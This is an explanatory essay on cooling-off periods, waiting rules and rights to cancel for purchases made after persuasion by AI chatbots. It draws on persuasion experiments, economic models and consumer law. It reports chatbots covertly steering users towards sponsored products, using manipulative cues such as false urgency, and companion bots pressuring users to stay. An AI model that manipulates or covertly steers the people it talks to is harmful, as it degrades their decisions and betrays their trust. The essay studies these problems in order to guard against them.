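# Cooling-off periods and deliberation delays for decisions made under AI persuasion

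## What a cooling-off period is, and why AI persuasion raises the question

A cooling-off period is the time between a seller persuading someone to make a choice and that choice becoming final. Many consumer laws provide one for door-to-door and telephone sales. The buyer either has to wait before the contract takes effect or may cancel it for some days afterwards. The reasoning is that people judge a purchase better once the seller has gone. People now also buy, invest, donate and take personal advice in conversation with AI systems, and it is not obvious that a cooling-off period would work for these decisions.

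Suppose a saver has £20,000 in a low-interest account. One evening she opens an investment company's chatbot and spends a quarter of an hour discussing what to do with the money. She does not know that the company has instructed the chatbot to favour a high-risk fund that the company runs. By the end she likes the fund, and the chatbot offers her a contract that commits the whole sum for five years, with a charge of 8% of that sum for leaving early. She can sign and pay by pressing one button.

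If she presses the button because the chatbot persuaded her, she has made a steered choice, meaning one that a persuader has moved towards an option someone instructed or paid it to favour. Such choices are easy to produce and hard to notice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which people picked an e-book with the help of a chatbot that was secretly promoting certain titles. About 61% chose a promoted title, against 22% of those who used an ordinary search page, and fewer than one in four chatbot users noticed any bias.

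The saver is invented, but her evening is plausible. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI systems shifted opinions further than champion debaters did, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind told people they were trying out an AI investment platform, asked them to split a hypothetical £1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, and prompted the model to argue for one of the two.

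Companies are moving the sale itself into the chat, so a user can now pay very soon after hearing the argument for buying. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers* that selling insurance through ChatGPT barely existed in January 2026 but was drawing insurers on both sides of the Atlantic by June. In October the insurer Ageas announced direct car insurance quotes in ChatGPT for British drivers, as Simms (2026) reported in *Ageas claims UK motor insurer first on ChatGPT*. Americans can look through current mortgage rates in ChatGPT with a plug-in described in PYMNTS's *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace* (2026). Bonk (2026), in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, reported on a Wallet feature that lets ChatGPT's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, make purchases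 for the user.

### Four ways to add time

A cooling-off measure is any rule or design that puts time between persuasion and the moment a choice becomes final. It can take four forms, and the saver's evening would end differently under each.

A seven-day waiting period could either prevent the saver from signing until a week after the chat, or let her sign that evening but delay the contract's effect by a week. The two versions have opposite results if she forgets about the decision. She keeps her savings if she has to come back to sign, but the money goes into the fund if the contract starts automatically. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, lists compulsory waits for gun purchases, abortion, sterilisation, marriage and divorce, and points out their shared drawback that they delay everybody, including people who had already thought the matter through. A man who had compared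 funds for three months before opening the chatbot would wait the same seven days as the saver.

A right to cancel lets her sign and pay at once, then gives her, say, fourteen days to undo the contract without penalty. This is what consumer lawyers usually mean by a cooling-off period. It places no burden on the well-prepared man, but it protects the saver only if she remembers the deadline, reopens the question and sends the notice. Inertia, the tendency to leave an earlier choice or a default in place whether or not one still prefers it, therefore helps the seller. In The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016), Paul Harrison, who wrote a Deakin University study of Australian telephone and doorstep selling, described sales staff who are trained to offer the right to cancel as a reason to sign now. His test subjects almost never cancelled, even when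 cancelling might have been in their interest.

A confirm-later rule reverses the default. The saver accepts the offer and the company holds the terms for her, but the contract lapses unless she accepts again after seven days. Inertia then makes the sale less likely, which protects her if the chatbot created her enthusiasm but harms her if she wanted the fund and forgot to confirm.

An in-chat pause is a delay, prompt or slower pace built into the conversation. The chatbot might wait two minutes before it shows the contract, or send shorter messages at longer intervals. It might also ask her to write down how much of the £20,000 she could stand to lose before it recommends anything. Designers use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps like this last one, which make people think or answer before they can accept an AI's suggestion. A pause is easy to add, but it lasts only minutes, and when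 it ends she is still at the same screen, in the same mood, talking to the same chatbot.

These differences affect how to interpret the evidence. If buyers seldom use a right to cancel, that may mean they are content, that fourteen days did not weaken the persuasion, or that they did not get round to cancelling. A confirm-later rule of the same length could produce quite a different result.

### Reasons and manipulation

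If everything the chatbot told the saver was true and the fund suits her, it is not clear what she needs protection from. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, similarly define rational persuasion as providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's own decision-making. The chatbot is using rational persuasion if it sets out the fund's fees and its worst years, but it is manipulating the saver if it falsely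 tells her that the offer closes at midnight. False urgency is one of eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues count in their transcripts, along with appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises.

Philosophers have not settled what makes the second kind of influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts the proposals into three rough families, which hold that manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people into faulty beliefs and emotions, or puts them under pressure that falls short of coercion. Each has trouble with ordinary examples. Nagging is manipulative but not hidden, and a charm offensive need not create any false belief. For online settings, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits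 weaknesses in how a person decides. By that standard, the saver's ignorance of the company's instruction matters a great deal, and more than the truth of the individual sentences.

Even with an agreed definition, the line is "hard to sustain in practice", as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Choosing what to mention and how to word it blurs the line further. More patients may agree to an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than to one described as having a 10% death rate, though both descriptions are accurate. Salvi and colleagues found something similar in their bookshop study. Conversations were most likely to end with a sponsored pick when the chatbot hedged about the other titles or described them in a flat line or two. Those habits predicted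 the outcome better than anything the chatbot did to promote the sponsored books. A chatbot that spends ten messages on the company's fund and one dull sentence on the alternatives may say nothing the saver could identify as false, and she can't inspect the reasons it left out.

Counting obvious manipulative cues does not solve the problem either. In policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues found such cues in 30.3% of the model's responses when they told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal and forbade it to deceive. Both versions influenced people more than printed information cards did, and the researchers detected no difference between the two. So a law that protected only manipulated buyers would need a test for manipulation that nobody has. A cooling-off measure avoids the need for one because it applies to a whole class of sales, whatever methods the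 seller used. But it also delays people who were convinced by good reasons.

### What may set an AI persuader apart

Human salespeople also steer, flatter and hurry their customers, and cooling-off laws developed in response to them. AI persuasion calls for additional or different protections only if it differs from human selling in ways that matter for the timing of decisions.

The best-documented difference is speed, and the volume that comes with it. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, human debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers held them to human length and pace. At 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, the saver meets a new one roughly every 25 seconds while also reading and typing,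 so she cannot check them as they come. She also cannot rely on her sense of what sounds wrong. In the same experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasive effects, and the share of false claims had almost no bearing on whether people felt that their partner had made things up. This is the most direct argument for giving her time, provided that she uses it to check the claims.

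It is less certain that personal tailoring sets AI persuasion apart. El-Sayed and colleagues worry that a system can adjust its approach to each reply and, over a long period of use, influence someone in steps too small to notice. But Simon, reviewing a British experiment with more than 42,000 participants, reports that tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics made them only slightly more persuasive, while including more facts made them much more so. Salvi and colleagues found that readers more often chose a sponsored book after chats with more personalised praise of those books. However, the models chose when to personalise, so this correlation may reflect which readers gave them more information to use.

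A chatbot is also available at two in the morning, when no adviser would be, and nobody at the company that runs it reads most of what it writes. Some chatbots also try to keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes six tactics that chatbots built for friendship or romance use when a user says goodbye, and the users stayed in conversation longer than they had intended.

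The persuader's presence after the sale may matter most for cooling-off measures. A doorstep seller leaves, and a large part of what the fourteen days give the buyer is time away from the seller. The saver's chatbot is still on her phone on day three. If she has doubts, it is the natural place to take them, and it will answer under the same instruction to favour the fund. Even an assistant with no such instruction may not suggest that she wait. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 real conversations about a purchase and found none in which the assistant advised the user to postpone or drop it. This is weak evidence at best, because the sample is small and selected, an AI system did the coding, and Tannenbaum works for the company that owns the data. Still, experience with doorstep sales covers buyers left alone to reconsider,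 not buyers who can keep consulting the persuader.

Some differences favour the buyer. No salesperson is sitting at the saver's kitchen table, and she can close the chat window without offending anyone. Simon also argues that outside the laboratory, the hard part of persuasion is getting someone's attention. That is a fair point about political campaigns, but it applies less to the saver, who opened the conversation herself.

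### What the evidence has to answer

A cooling-off measure can help the saver in the way its supporters imagine only if the persuasive effect fades quickly enough. This fading is called decay. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect was gone when they retested participants after five to ten months, but this doesn't show whether it would fade within a fourteen-day cancellation period. Over a shorter span, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that persisted for at least two weeks and if anything grew.

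A delay may reduce the number of choices people make without improving them. Imagine that 100 people sign the saver's contract, that the fund suits 60 of them, and that the other 40 would never have chosen it without the steering. A waiting period then cuts the total to 50. If those 50 are 30 suited and 20 steered buyers, the mix has not changed, and the rule has kept as many as 30 people from something that was good for them. If they are 48 suited and 2 steered buyers, the rule has worked as intended. Total sales are the same in both cases. Grossmann's paper opens with a story about Leibniz, who thought of marrying at fifty. The person he had in mind asked for time to reflect, Leibniz reflected too, and the marriage never happened. The delay changed the outcome, but we can't tell from the story whether it was for the better.

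No single kind of evidence answers all of this. Theory can identify the conditions under which a delay should help, but not how often real buyers meet them. Legal texts show which sales legislators singled out and what they required, but not whether the rules worked. Surveys, sales records and case reports show how many buyers cancel and what they complain of. They don't show what the same people would have done without a right to cancel, and chat logs like Tannenbaum's don't even record whether the user bought anything. Natural experiments, in which researchers compare places or years with and without a compulsory wait, capture real decisions with real consequences, though the decisions concern things like guns and any persuader was human. Controlled experiments on delay assign the wait at random and so can isolate its effect, usually for modest stakes and over a short time. Experiments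 on AI persuasion measure how far a chatbot moves people, most often within minutes of the chat and among paid volunteers. Salvi and colleagues tested one shopping session with books that cost ten dollars at most. In the investment task of Akbulut and colleagues, the closest to the saver's case, the real money that British participants thought they were risking was a £1 bonus.

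## Theory: when time should change a choice and when it should not

A week's wait can change the saver's decision only if something else changes during that week. She might calm down, find a better offer, or learn something about the fund. These match the three economic grounds for cooling-off periods that Rekaiti and Van den Bergh gave in their 2000 comparison of European consumer laws: irrational behaviour, situational monopoly and asymmetric information.

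Irrational behaviour here means agreeing, under pressure or in excitement, to something a person would refuse when calm. Time helps because the pressure stops and the excitement passes.

A seller has a situational monopoly when many competitors exist but none are present at the sale. The buyer cannot compare offers, so the seller can charge more than the going price. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) collects testimony from American hearings held in 1971 on doorstep selling. David Cashdan of the Consumer Federation of America described a home owner who cannot walk out on the salesman and "has no opportunity to compare values". Time lets such a buyer look at rival offers.

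Asymmetric information means that the seller knows more about the product than the buyer does. Eidenmüller (2011) explains in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* that whether time corrects this depends on the product. Someone who orders a coat online can try it on when it arrives. Economists call the coat an experience good because the buyer discovers its quality by using it. Legal advice is a credence good, which means that the client can't judge its quality even after receiving it, so a cancellation period doesn't help her judge it. Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, model a trade-off that fits experience goods better than credence goods. Buyers learn about goods by having them, but sellers lose money on goods that come back worth less. They find a plausible economic basis for a right to cancel, at least as a default rule. Eidenmüller objects that all buyers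 pay for such a right through higher prices, including those who never use it. For goods sold at a distance, he would make sellers offer two contracts, one with the right and a slightly cheaper one without.

The saver's fund fits two of the three grounds badly. Owning it for fourteen days would tell her almost nothing about how it will do over five years. The company has no monopoly over her, because she can easily look up rival funds online, although she has to think of doing so. The complexity of the contract is not a good argument for delay either. Eidenmüller's condition for a right to cancel is that whatever distorted the buyer's judgement normally disappears within the period, and people do not become better at understanding complicated contracts within two weeks of signing them. He nevertheless defends a compulsory right to cancel for credit, timeshares and life insurance, because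 a mistake can be ruinous, salespeople often apply pressure as well, and the buyer can use the time to ask somebody. The last reason applies most easily to the saver.

Eidenmüller also thought that online buyers needed less protection from pressure, because they could reflect at home without a seller talking to them. That was reasonable in 2011, but online buyers may now be talking to a chatbot that argues for a fund, as a seller would.

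### Projection bias

The case for delay now rests mainly on irrational behaviour. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) traces how government advisers replaced the older consumer-protection arguments with arguments from behavioural science over the twentieth century. The most precise of these is in Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). Projection bias is people's tendency to underestimate how much their tastes will change, even though they know which way they will change.

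An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, described by Loewenstein and his co-authors, shows the pattern. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they could expect to be hungry or full. Among those who could expect to be full, 26% of the workers who were full when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 42% of those who were hungry. Among those who were hungry when they chose and could expect to be hungry again, 78% picked an unhealthy snack. So the hungry workers allowed for being full next week, but not enough.

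In the model, the predicted value of something is a weighted average:

predicted value = (1 − α) × its true future value + α × its value in one's present state

The weight α runs from 0, where the person predicts her future feelings correctly, to 1, where she assumes she will always feel as she does now. Suppose a tent costs £120 and would give her 100 days of use, worth £1 a day on average, so she should not buy it. But on a sunny Saturday in the shop, camping feels worth £2 a day. With an α of 0.3, she values the tent at 0.7 × £100 + 0.3 × £200 = £130 and buys it.

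People misjudge how strong states such as craving, fear, anger or sexual arousal affect their choices, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. People in a cold state underestimate how much such feelings will drive them, and people in a hot state act as if the feeling will last. One study offered heroin addicts a choice between cash and an extra dose of a substitute drug, with either to be delivered five days later. Those who chose just before they received a dose valued the extra one almost twice as highly as those who chose just after.

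Projection bias can also make people buy too little. On a wet Monday the same shopper would undervalue a tent that was worth having. If she had only one chance to buy, the two errors would be equally likely. But if she decides not to buy, she can come back another day, whereas she usually can't reverse a purchase. Loewenstein and colleagues show that, with repeated chances, a biased buyer always ends up with the things she should buy and some she should not, because one unusually keen day is enough for her to buy. A chatbot that she can consult at any hour increases the number of such days.

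This gives sellers a reason to excite buyers and make it quick to pay before the excitement fades. Loewenstein and colleagues mention sales hype, mood-inducing music and one-click shopping. A cooling-off law lets some buyers cancel, and it gives sellers who lose money on each cancellation less reason to work buyers up. If this deterrent is strong, the law might do a lot of good even if few people cancel.

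### A worked example

Take a blender that costs £100 and is worth £60 to a particular man. A chatbot's pitch adds £70 of enthusiasm, which halves every day. After *t* days he values the blender at

60 + 70 × 0.5^*t*

On the spot, he values the blender at £130, so he buys it and ends up £40 worse off than if he had refused. Under a three-day waiting period, his £70 of enthusiasm shrinks to £8.75 by the time he can buy. He then values the blender at £68.75, less than its £100 price, and declines. A shorter wait would be enough, since after about 19 hours his enthusiasm falls below the £40 needed to justify the price. If his enthusiasm halved every week instead of every day, £52 of it would remain on day three and he would still buy. The wait would then have to last nearly six days.

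If he instead has a right to cancel, he has to find the form, pack the blender, queue at the post office and chase the refund. If that hassle costs him the equivalent of £45, the £100 refund is worth only £55 to him. The blender is worth £68.75 to him on day three and £60 once all his enthusiasm has gone, so he keeps it. He regrets buying it but is right not to send it back. Extending the cancellation period to a month or a year would make no difference.

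A right to cancel can help him only if the hassle costs less than £40, the gap between what he paid and what the blender is worth to him. If the hassle costs £20, he would cancel after about 43 hours, so a three-day period would be enough. If it costs £35, he would not want to cancel until almost the end of the fourth day. A three-day period would then be too short, but a fourteen-day period would work if he still remembered that he could cancel. Making cancellation easier can therefore help more than lengthening the period.

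A confirm-later rule shifts the effort from buyers who want to cancel to buyers who want to keep their order. This buyer would let the order lapse after three days even if confirming took no effort. But a woman who values the blender at £120 would gain £20 by buying it, and if she values the time and attention needed to confirm at £25, she will let her order lapse too. If confirming took one tap, she would get the blender.

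Finally, suppose the pitch permanently convinced the man that the blender was worth £105 to him, without producing any enthusiasm. He buys on the spot, and he would also buy after three or thirty days because his belief doesn't fade. Waiting only postpones a small gain if he is right about the £105, and it doesn't prevent a £40 loss if the blender is still worth only £60 to him.

### How sellers would respond

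The blender's price stayed the same under every rule, which is unrealistic because a seller can respond to a new rule by changing the price, the pitch or the cancellation terms. Michel and Stenzel (2019), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, let a single seller reset the price for buyers who have projection bias. They compare a confirm-later rule, which they call a mandatory cooling-off period, with a return policy, which lets buyers cancel at no cost.

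Some invented figures illustrate their equations. Each buyer is keen half the time and indifferent the other half. The product costs £40 to make. It is worth £150 to a buyer who is keen when he uses it and £50 to one who is indifferent, or £100 on average. With an α of 0.6, buyers who are keen today expect it to be worth £130, and indifferent ones expect £70.

With no rule, the seller earns the most by charging £130 and selling only to the keen half, who lose £30 each on average. Under the confirm-later rule, only buyers who are keen twice would pay that price, and only a quarter are. The seller now earns more by cutting the price to £70 and selling to everybody, so buyers gain £30 each on average. With the free right to cancel, the seller raises the price to £150. Keen buyers order, but half of them have lost interest when the product arrives and send it back. The rest pay exactly what it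 is worth to them, so no buyer gains or loses.

If the product costs £60 to make, the ranking of the two rules reverses. Selling to everybody at £70 is no longer attractive, so under the confirm-later rule the seller keeps the price at £130, and the few who confirm still lose £30 each on average. The free right to cancel still leaves nobody worse off. Michel and Stenzel conclude that neither rule is better in general. Two of their assumptions matter for the saver. The first is that cancelling is free. In the blender example it cost £45, which made the right to cancel useless. The second is that buyers learn nothing new about the product while they wait to confirm.

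The model of sales advice in *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) is closer to the chatbot case. A seller has private information about whether a product suits the customer and chooses whether to recommend it. A seller who profits from every sale will recommend the product to everyone, so wary customers will ignore the advice. A generous refund makes the advice believable if each cancellation costs the seller money. Customers whom the product does not suit are the most likely to cancel, so bad advice is no longer profitable. When customers are wary, sellers therefore offer generous terms voluntarily, and a law requiring even more generous terms would only cause wasteful cancellations.

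Credulous customers believe the sales talk and underestimate how likely they are to want their money back, so the seller can overcharge them and offer stingy cancellation terms. A legal minimum for those terms helps in this case. When a market contains both kinds of customer, the minimum can also make it less profitable to target only the credulous ones.

Chatbot users seem closer to credulous, at least in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where most participants noticed no bias. The argument also fits a company that gives a chatbot one instruction for thousands of customers, because the company would directly weigh expected cancellations when writing it. But Inderst and Ottaviani assume that customers learn how well the product suits them while they can still cancel. The saver would not learn that within fourteen days, so her right to cancel would do little to deter the company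 from giving her bad advice.

### When delay strengthens the choice

In the theories discussed so far, the buyer's judgement either improves with time or stays the same. Some psychological theories predict that it gets worse, particularly after she has signed.

People like to be consistent with what they have already done. Once the saver has committed £20,000, she has a motive to notice the fund's good years and skip the article about its charges. Doing so helps her avoid the discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Eidenmüller regards this tendency as a serious weakness of the right to cancel, because it can lead people to keep contracts that are plainly bad for them.

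Ownership has a similar effect. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to part with it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. Those without a mug underestimated the change, guessing on average that owners would ask $4.39. So buyers may sign believing that they can easily change their minds, and then find that they no longer want to. Suppose that cancelling the blender order costs £25 in hassle. The man would in effect get £75 for something worth £60 to him, so he should cancel. But if owning the blender raises its value to him by £20, to £80, he keeps it. Eidenmüller would not base policy on this effect, because he sees no reason to treat the price people would pay as truer than the price they would accept. That objection is weaker when the buyer did not foresee the change.

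Both forces act mainly on people who have already said yes, so a waiting period before signing largely avoids them. If the saver signs that evening and only the start of the contract is delayed, she already has a decision to defend, even though she does not own the fund yet.

Hoeppner (2014), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, argues that a right to cancel gives the seller an incentive to secure a commitment strong enough to outlast the cooling-off period. The psychologist Robert Cialdini found that sales organisations had responded to cooling-off rules this way, for instance by having customers fill in the sales agreement themselves. Hoeppner predicts that too many people will sign and too few will cancel, because the psychological pull of the deal and the trouble of cancelling reinforce each other. Paul Harrison described sales staff who offer the right to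 cancel as a reason to sign now, which suggests how too many people could come to sign. A chatbot could secure the same commitment Cialdini described by asking the saver to type out her reasons for wanting the fund. That request would look very like an in-chat pause meant to make her think.

Hoeppner would presume that the buyer withdraws unless she says otherwise, which amounts to a confirm-later rule. Eidenmüller considered and rejected the same idea. He argued that most buyers would confirm, so the rule would add a step to many sound contracts, and that some people would order things, use them for a fortnight and let the contract lapse. Neither problem looks serious for the saver. She can confirm by pressing a button, and if no money moves until she does, she has nothing to use for free in the meantime. The company would bear a different risk if it promised her a fixed price for the fund,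 since she could wait to see whether the market rose before confirming. It could avoid that risk by using the price on the day she confirms.

Even a delay before signing can do harm through the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time to people who had a reason to distrust it when they received it. They discount the message at first, but later they remember the argument and forget why they doubted it. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the research in 2004 and found the effect when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong first impression. It was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message rather than before.

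A chatbot that argues for the fund and then discloses that the company pays it to recommend the fund would match that last condition. Suppose the arguments in the blender example raise the man's estimate from £60 to £105, and a disclosure at the end lowers it to £75. He declines. A week later he remembers what the blender can do but not who was paying for the recommendation, so his estimate drifts back above £100 and he buys. A waiting period would then have increased sales. The obvious precaution is to put the disclosure at the start and repeat it at the moment of purchase. However, this argument extrapolates from research on opinions, and the effect would not arise for a buyer who never learned of the payment.

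### When the persuader mainly supplies claims

Most of the theory in favour of delay is about moods, but AI systems seem to persuade largely by supplying information, such as the many checkable claims in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If the saver leaves the chat believing that the fund has beaten its rivals for ten years, she may not be excited. Like the man who has come to think that his blender is worth £105, she has acquired a new belief.

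Beliefs can fade too. If she forgets the ten-year record, she may lose her reason for wanting the fund, or she may still remember that the fund was good. Theory doesn't settle which is more likely. The one firm prediction is that time alone should weaken a belief less than a mood, so the effect of a delay should depend on what people do during it. Suppose 100 buyers hold the same false belief, and 10 of them would look it up within a day if they had to wait. A one-day wait stops those 10 from buying. A thirty-day wait also stops 10, unless the extra weeks lead more people to check. A rule that got half of the buyers to look it up on the first day would stop 50.

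Checking exposes false statements much better than it exposes omissions. A buyer who heard almost nothing about the alternatives still needs something to compare the offer with. This recreates a version of the situational monopoly, because the buyer can choose any of the rival funds but has heard a case for only one.

The source people consult during the wait also matters. Suppose the man with the fading enthusiasm goes back to the chatbot on day two of his three-day wait, when £17.50 of the original £70 is left, and a second conversation adds another £70. By day three the total has halved to £43.75. He values the blender at £103.75 and buys it, so the return visit has undone the effect of the wait. Waiting may also fail to help a buyer who holds a false belief if he checks it with the same chatbot.

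The two accounts also have different implications for pauses within the chat. If the problem is enthusiasm that halves every day, a two-minute pause barely helps, cutting the £70 only to about £69.93. If the problem is a false claim, two minutes may be enough to look it up, and a prompt that gets the saver to check the fund's exit charge could help her more than a silent week.

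## Laws that impose a delay or a right to cancel

Legislators began writing delays into sales law in the 1960s, decades before economists modelled projection bias, mostly to protect buyers from sales pressure. They usually gave buyers a right to cancel. A few laws go further and prohibit money or goods from changing hands for some days, while many of the newer rules for AI systems only require companies to disclose information to users.

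### From hire purchase to the doorstep

Britain's Hire-Purchase Act 1964 gave people who had signed an instalment agreement away from the seller's premises a few days to cancel it. Under hire purchase, a family could take a television home and pay for it over several years, but owned it only after the last payment, so a hasty signature could leave them in debt for years. Sovern traces the law to the Molony Report of 1962, in which a government committee argued that a cooling-off period would give buyers time to understand the agreement and weigh it against their needs and resources. But the committee found letting one party cancel a finished bargain "novel and not inherently attractive". It also expected evasion, since a salesman willing to trick a customer might also lie to the finance company about when and how the customer had signed.

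Michigan passed a similar law in 1965, and other American states soon followed. In 1968 Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act, which gives borrowers three business days to cancel many loans secured on their home, though not the mortgage they use to buy it. Regulations under the act bar the lender from paying out the money until the three days are over, so a borrower who cancels has no loan money to return. Congress also considered a law on doorstep selling but did not pass one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, held hearings in 1971 and published its own rule in October 1972. State legislatures have passed hundreds of cancellation laws, many for particular trades such as dance lessons, gyms and hearing aids.

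Witnesses at those hearings, whose testimony Sovern collects, described several ways a home visit weakens a buyer. Dianne McKaig of the Michigan Consumer Council said that salesmen exploited good manners, because people are embarrassed to ask someone to leave their house. Richard Givens mentioned the discount a salesman supposedly could not offer if he had to come back. Elasko Thigpen, who ran a legal aid office in Illinois, described vacuum cleaner salesmen who got through the door by holding out a $5 cheque.

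At earlier hearings in Congress, Maryland's attorney general had submitted a camera company's sales script. In it, the salesman first quotes $9.97 a year. Once the family agrees that this fits their budget, he asks whether they could pay $9.97 every month instead, to save the company 14 years of bookkeeping. The family would then pay about $150 in fifteen months, after first agreeing to about $10 a year.

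Supporters also expected the rule to change how companies sold. Senator Frank Moss argued that sellers would have no point in rushing a customer into signing if the decision still had to make sense to the customer afterwards. Senator Warren Magnuson thought honest doorstep sellers would benefit, because wary customers would buy more readily if they could cancel a bad deal. Inderst and Ottaviani later built much the same idea into their model of sales advice.

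There was only weak evidence that the problem was widespread. Wisconsin's attorney general had received 3,000 complaints, 670 of them about doorstep sales. McKaig counted 68 out of 800 in Michigan and said these were not reliable statistics. Some state officials told the FTC that complaints had fallen sharply after their states passed cooling-off laws, but Sovern points out that other statements undermined this claim.

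Some of this testimony doesn't apply to chatbots. Givens had also complained that nobody supervises a commission salesman in a living room, so his employer can later disown whatever he promised. A company that sells through a chatbot writes its instructions and can keep a full transcript, which should make the chatbot's promises harder to disown. But a chatbot could use the vanishing discount or the $9.97 script with little change, because both consist entirely of words.

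### Who can cancel now

The Federal Trade Commission's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* still depends on a personal encounter. It covers sales of consumer goods and services that the seller or a representative solicits in person and the buyer agrees to somewhere other than the seller's place of business, even if the buyer invited the seller. The buyer can cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale. The seller must give the buyer two copies of a cancellation form and tell the buyer aloud about the right to cancel.

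The Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule applies to sales of $25 or more in the buyer's home. *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) raised the minimum to $130 for sales in temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. The rule excludes real estate, insurance, securities sold by a registered broker-dealer, emergency purchases, and repairs that the buyer asked for. It also excludes sales made entirely by mail or telephone, and the FTC's advice to consumers lists sales made entirely online as excluded too. For the sales it covers, the rule gives the buyer time away from the salesman before the choice becomes final. But the seller may take the money at once, and the sale stands unless the buyer cancels.

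European law protects many more buyers. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive, gives consumers 14 days to withdraw, without giving a reason, from a contract made away from the seller's premises or at a distance, where the two sides never met in person. The 14 days start on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services and digital content. If the seller fails to mention the right, the period runs for up to another twelve months. Sellers may deliver and take payment from the first day, so this too is only a right to cancel. Buyers usually pay the return postage, and they can lose part of the refund if they have used the goods more than necessary to examine them.

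The right to withdraw has many exceptions. Buyers can't withdraw from purchases of custom-made or perishable goods, hotel bookings for fixed dates, or anything whose price moves with financial markets. The directive does not cover healthcare, gambling or the sale of homes. Buyers of digital content such as films, games and e-books lose the right as soon as the download or stream begins, provided that they agreed to an immediate start, acknowledged that this would end their right, and received a confirmation. A seller can collect the agreement and the acknowledgement on the order page. The chatbot in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues promoted e-books, so a European who bought one and opened it straight away would usually have no time to reconsider. Subscribers to a continuing digital service can still withdraw within the 14 days, but may have to pay for the days already used.

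Two optional provisions come closer to a delay. For sales by telephone, EU governments may decide that buyers are bound only once they have signed the offer or agreed in writing. This resembles a confirm-later rule, but it sets no minimum wait, so a buyer could sign immediately. For sales away from the seller's premises, governments may keep older national laws that stop the seller from collecting payment for a set period. Neither option covers sales in a written chat, and governments can't extend them to those sales because the directive forbids national rules that are stricter or looser than its own except where it allows them. For example, a country may extend the 14-day cancellation period to 30 days for uninvited home visits, but not for chatbot sales.

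Under the European Union's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), which has applied since 19 June 2026, cancelling online should be about as easy as buying. Sellers must provide a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, on the interface where the buyer made the contract, and keep it visible for the whole withdrawal period. The buyer confirms with a second button, and the seller acknowledges the withdrawal in writing. Buyers can still withdraw by form or email, as ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* explains. Not all countries put the directive into national law on time. Belgium had still not done so when Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* came out, shortly before the deadline.

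In the blender example, the button would save the buyer from searching for a form, but the buyer would still have to pack and post the blender. The button could make more difference for services, which don't need to be sent back. It should also let a chatbot's customers cancel without arguing with the chatbot.

Britain kept the 14-day right after leaving the EU and is due to extend it for subscriptions. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, customers will get a further 14 days to cancel when a free or cheap trial becomes a full-price subscription, and again when a contract renews for a year or longer. Customers can still waive the initial right for digital content but can't waive the additional ones, according to Reed Smith's *Enforcement delay and waiver dismay*. The government rejected the industry's objection that people would "binge and cancel". Customers who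 cancel in one of the later periods will get a proportionate refund. The government has moved the start date more than once, most recently bringing it forward to January 2027, according to TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM*. At the time of that announcement, the provisions were not in force and still needed secondary legislation, according to Subscription Insider's *UK Accelerates Subscription Rules to January 2027, Shortening Compliance Runway* (2026). Because the later periods open weeks or months after the sales pitch, when customers know whether they use the product, they do more to counter inertia than persuasion.

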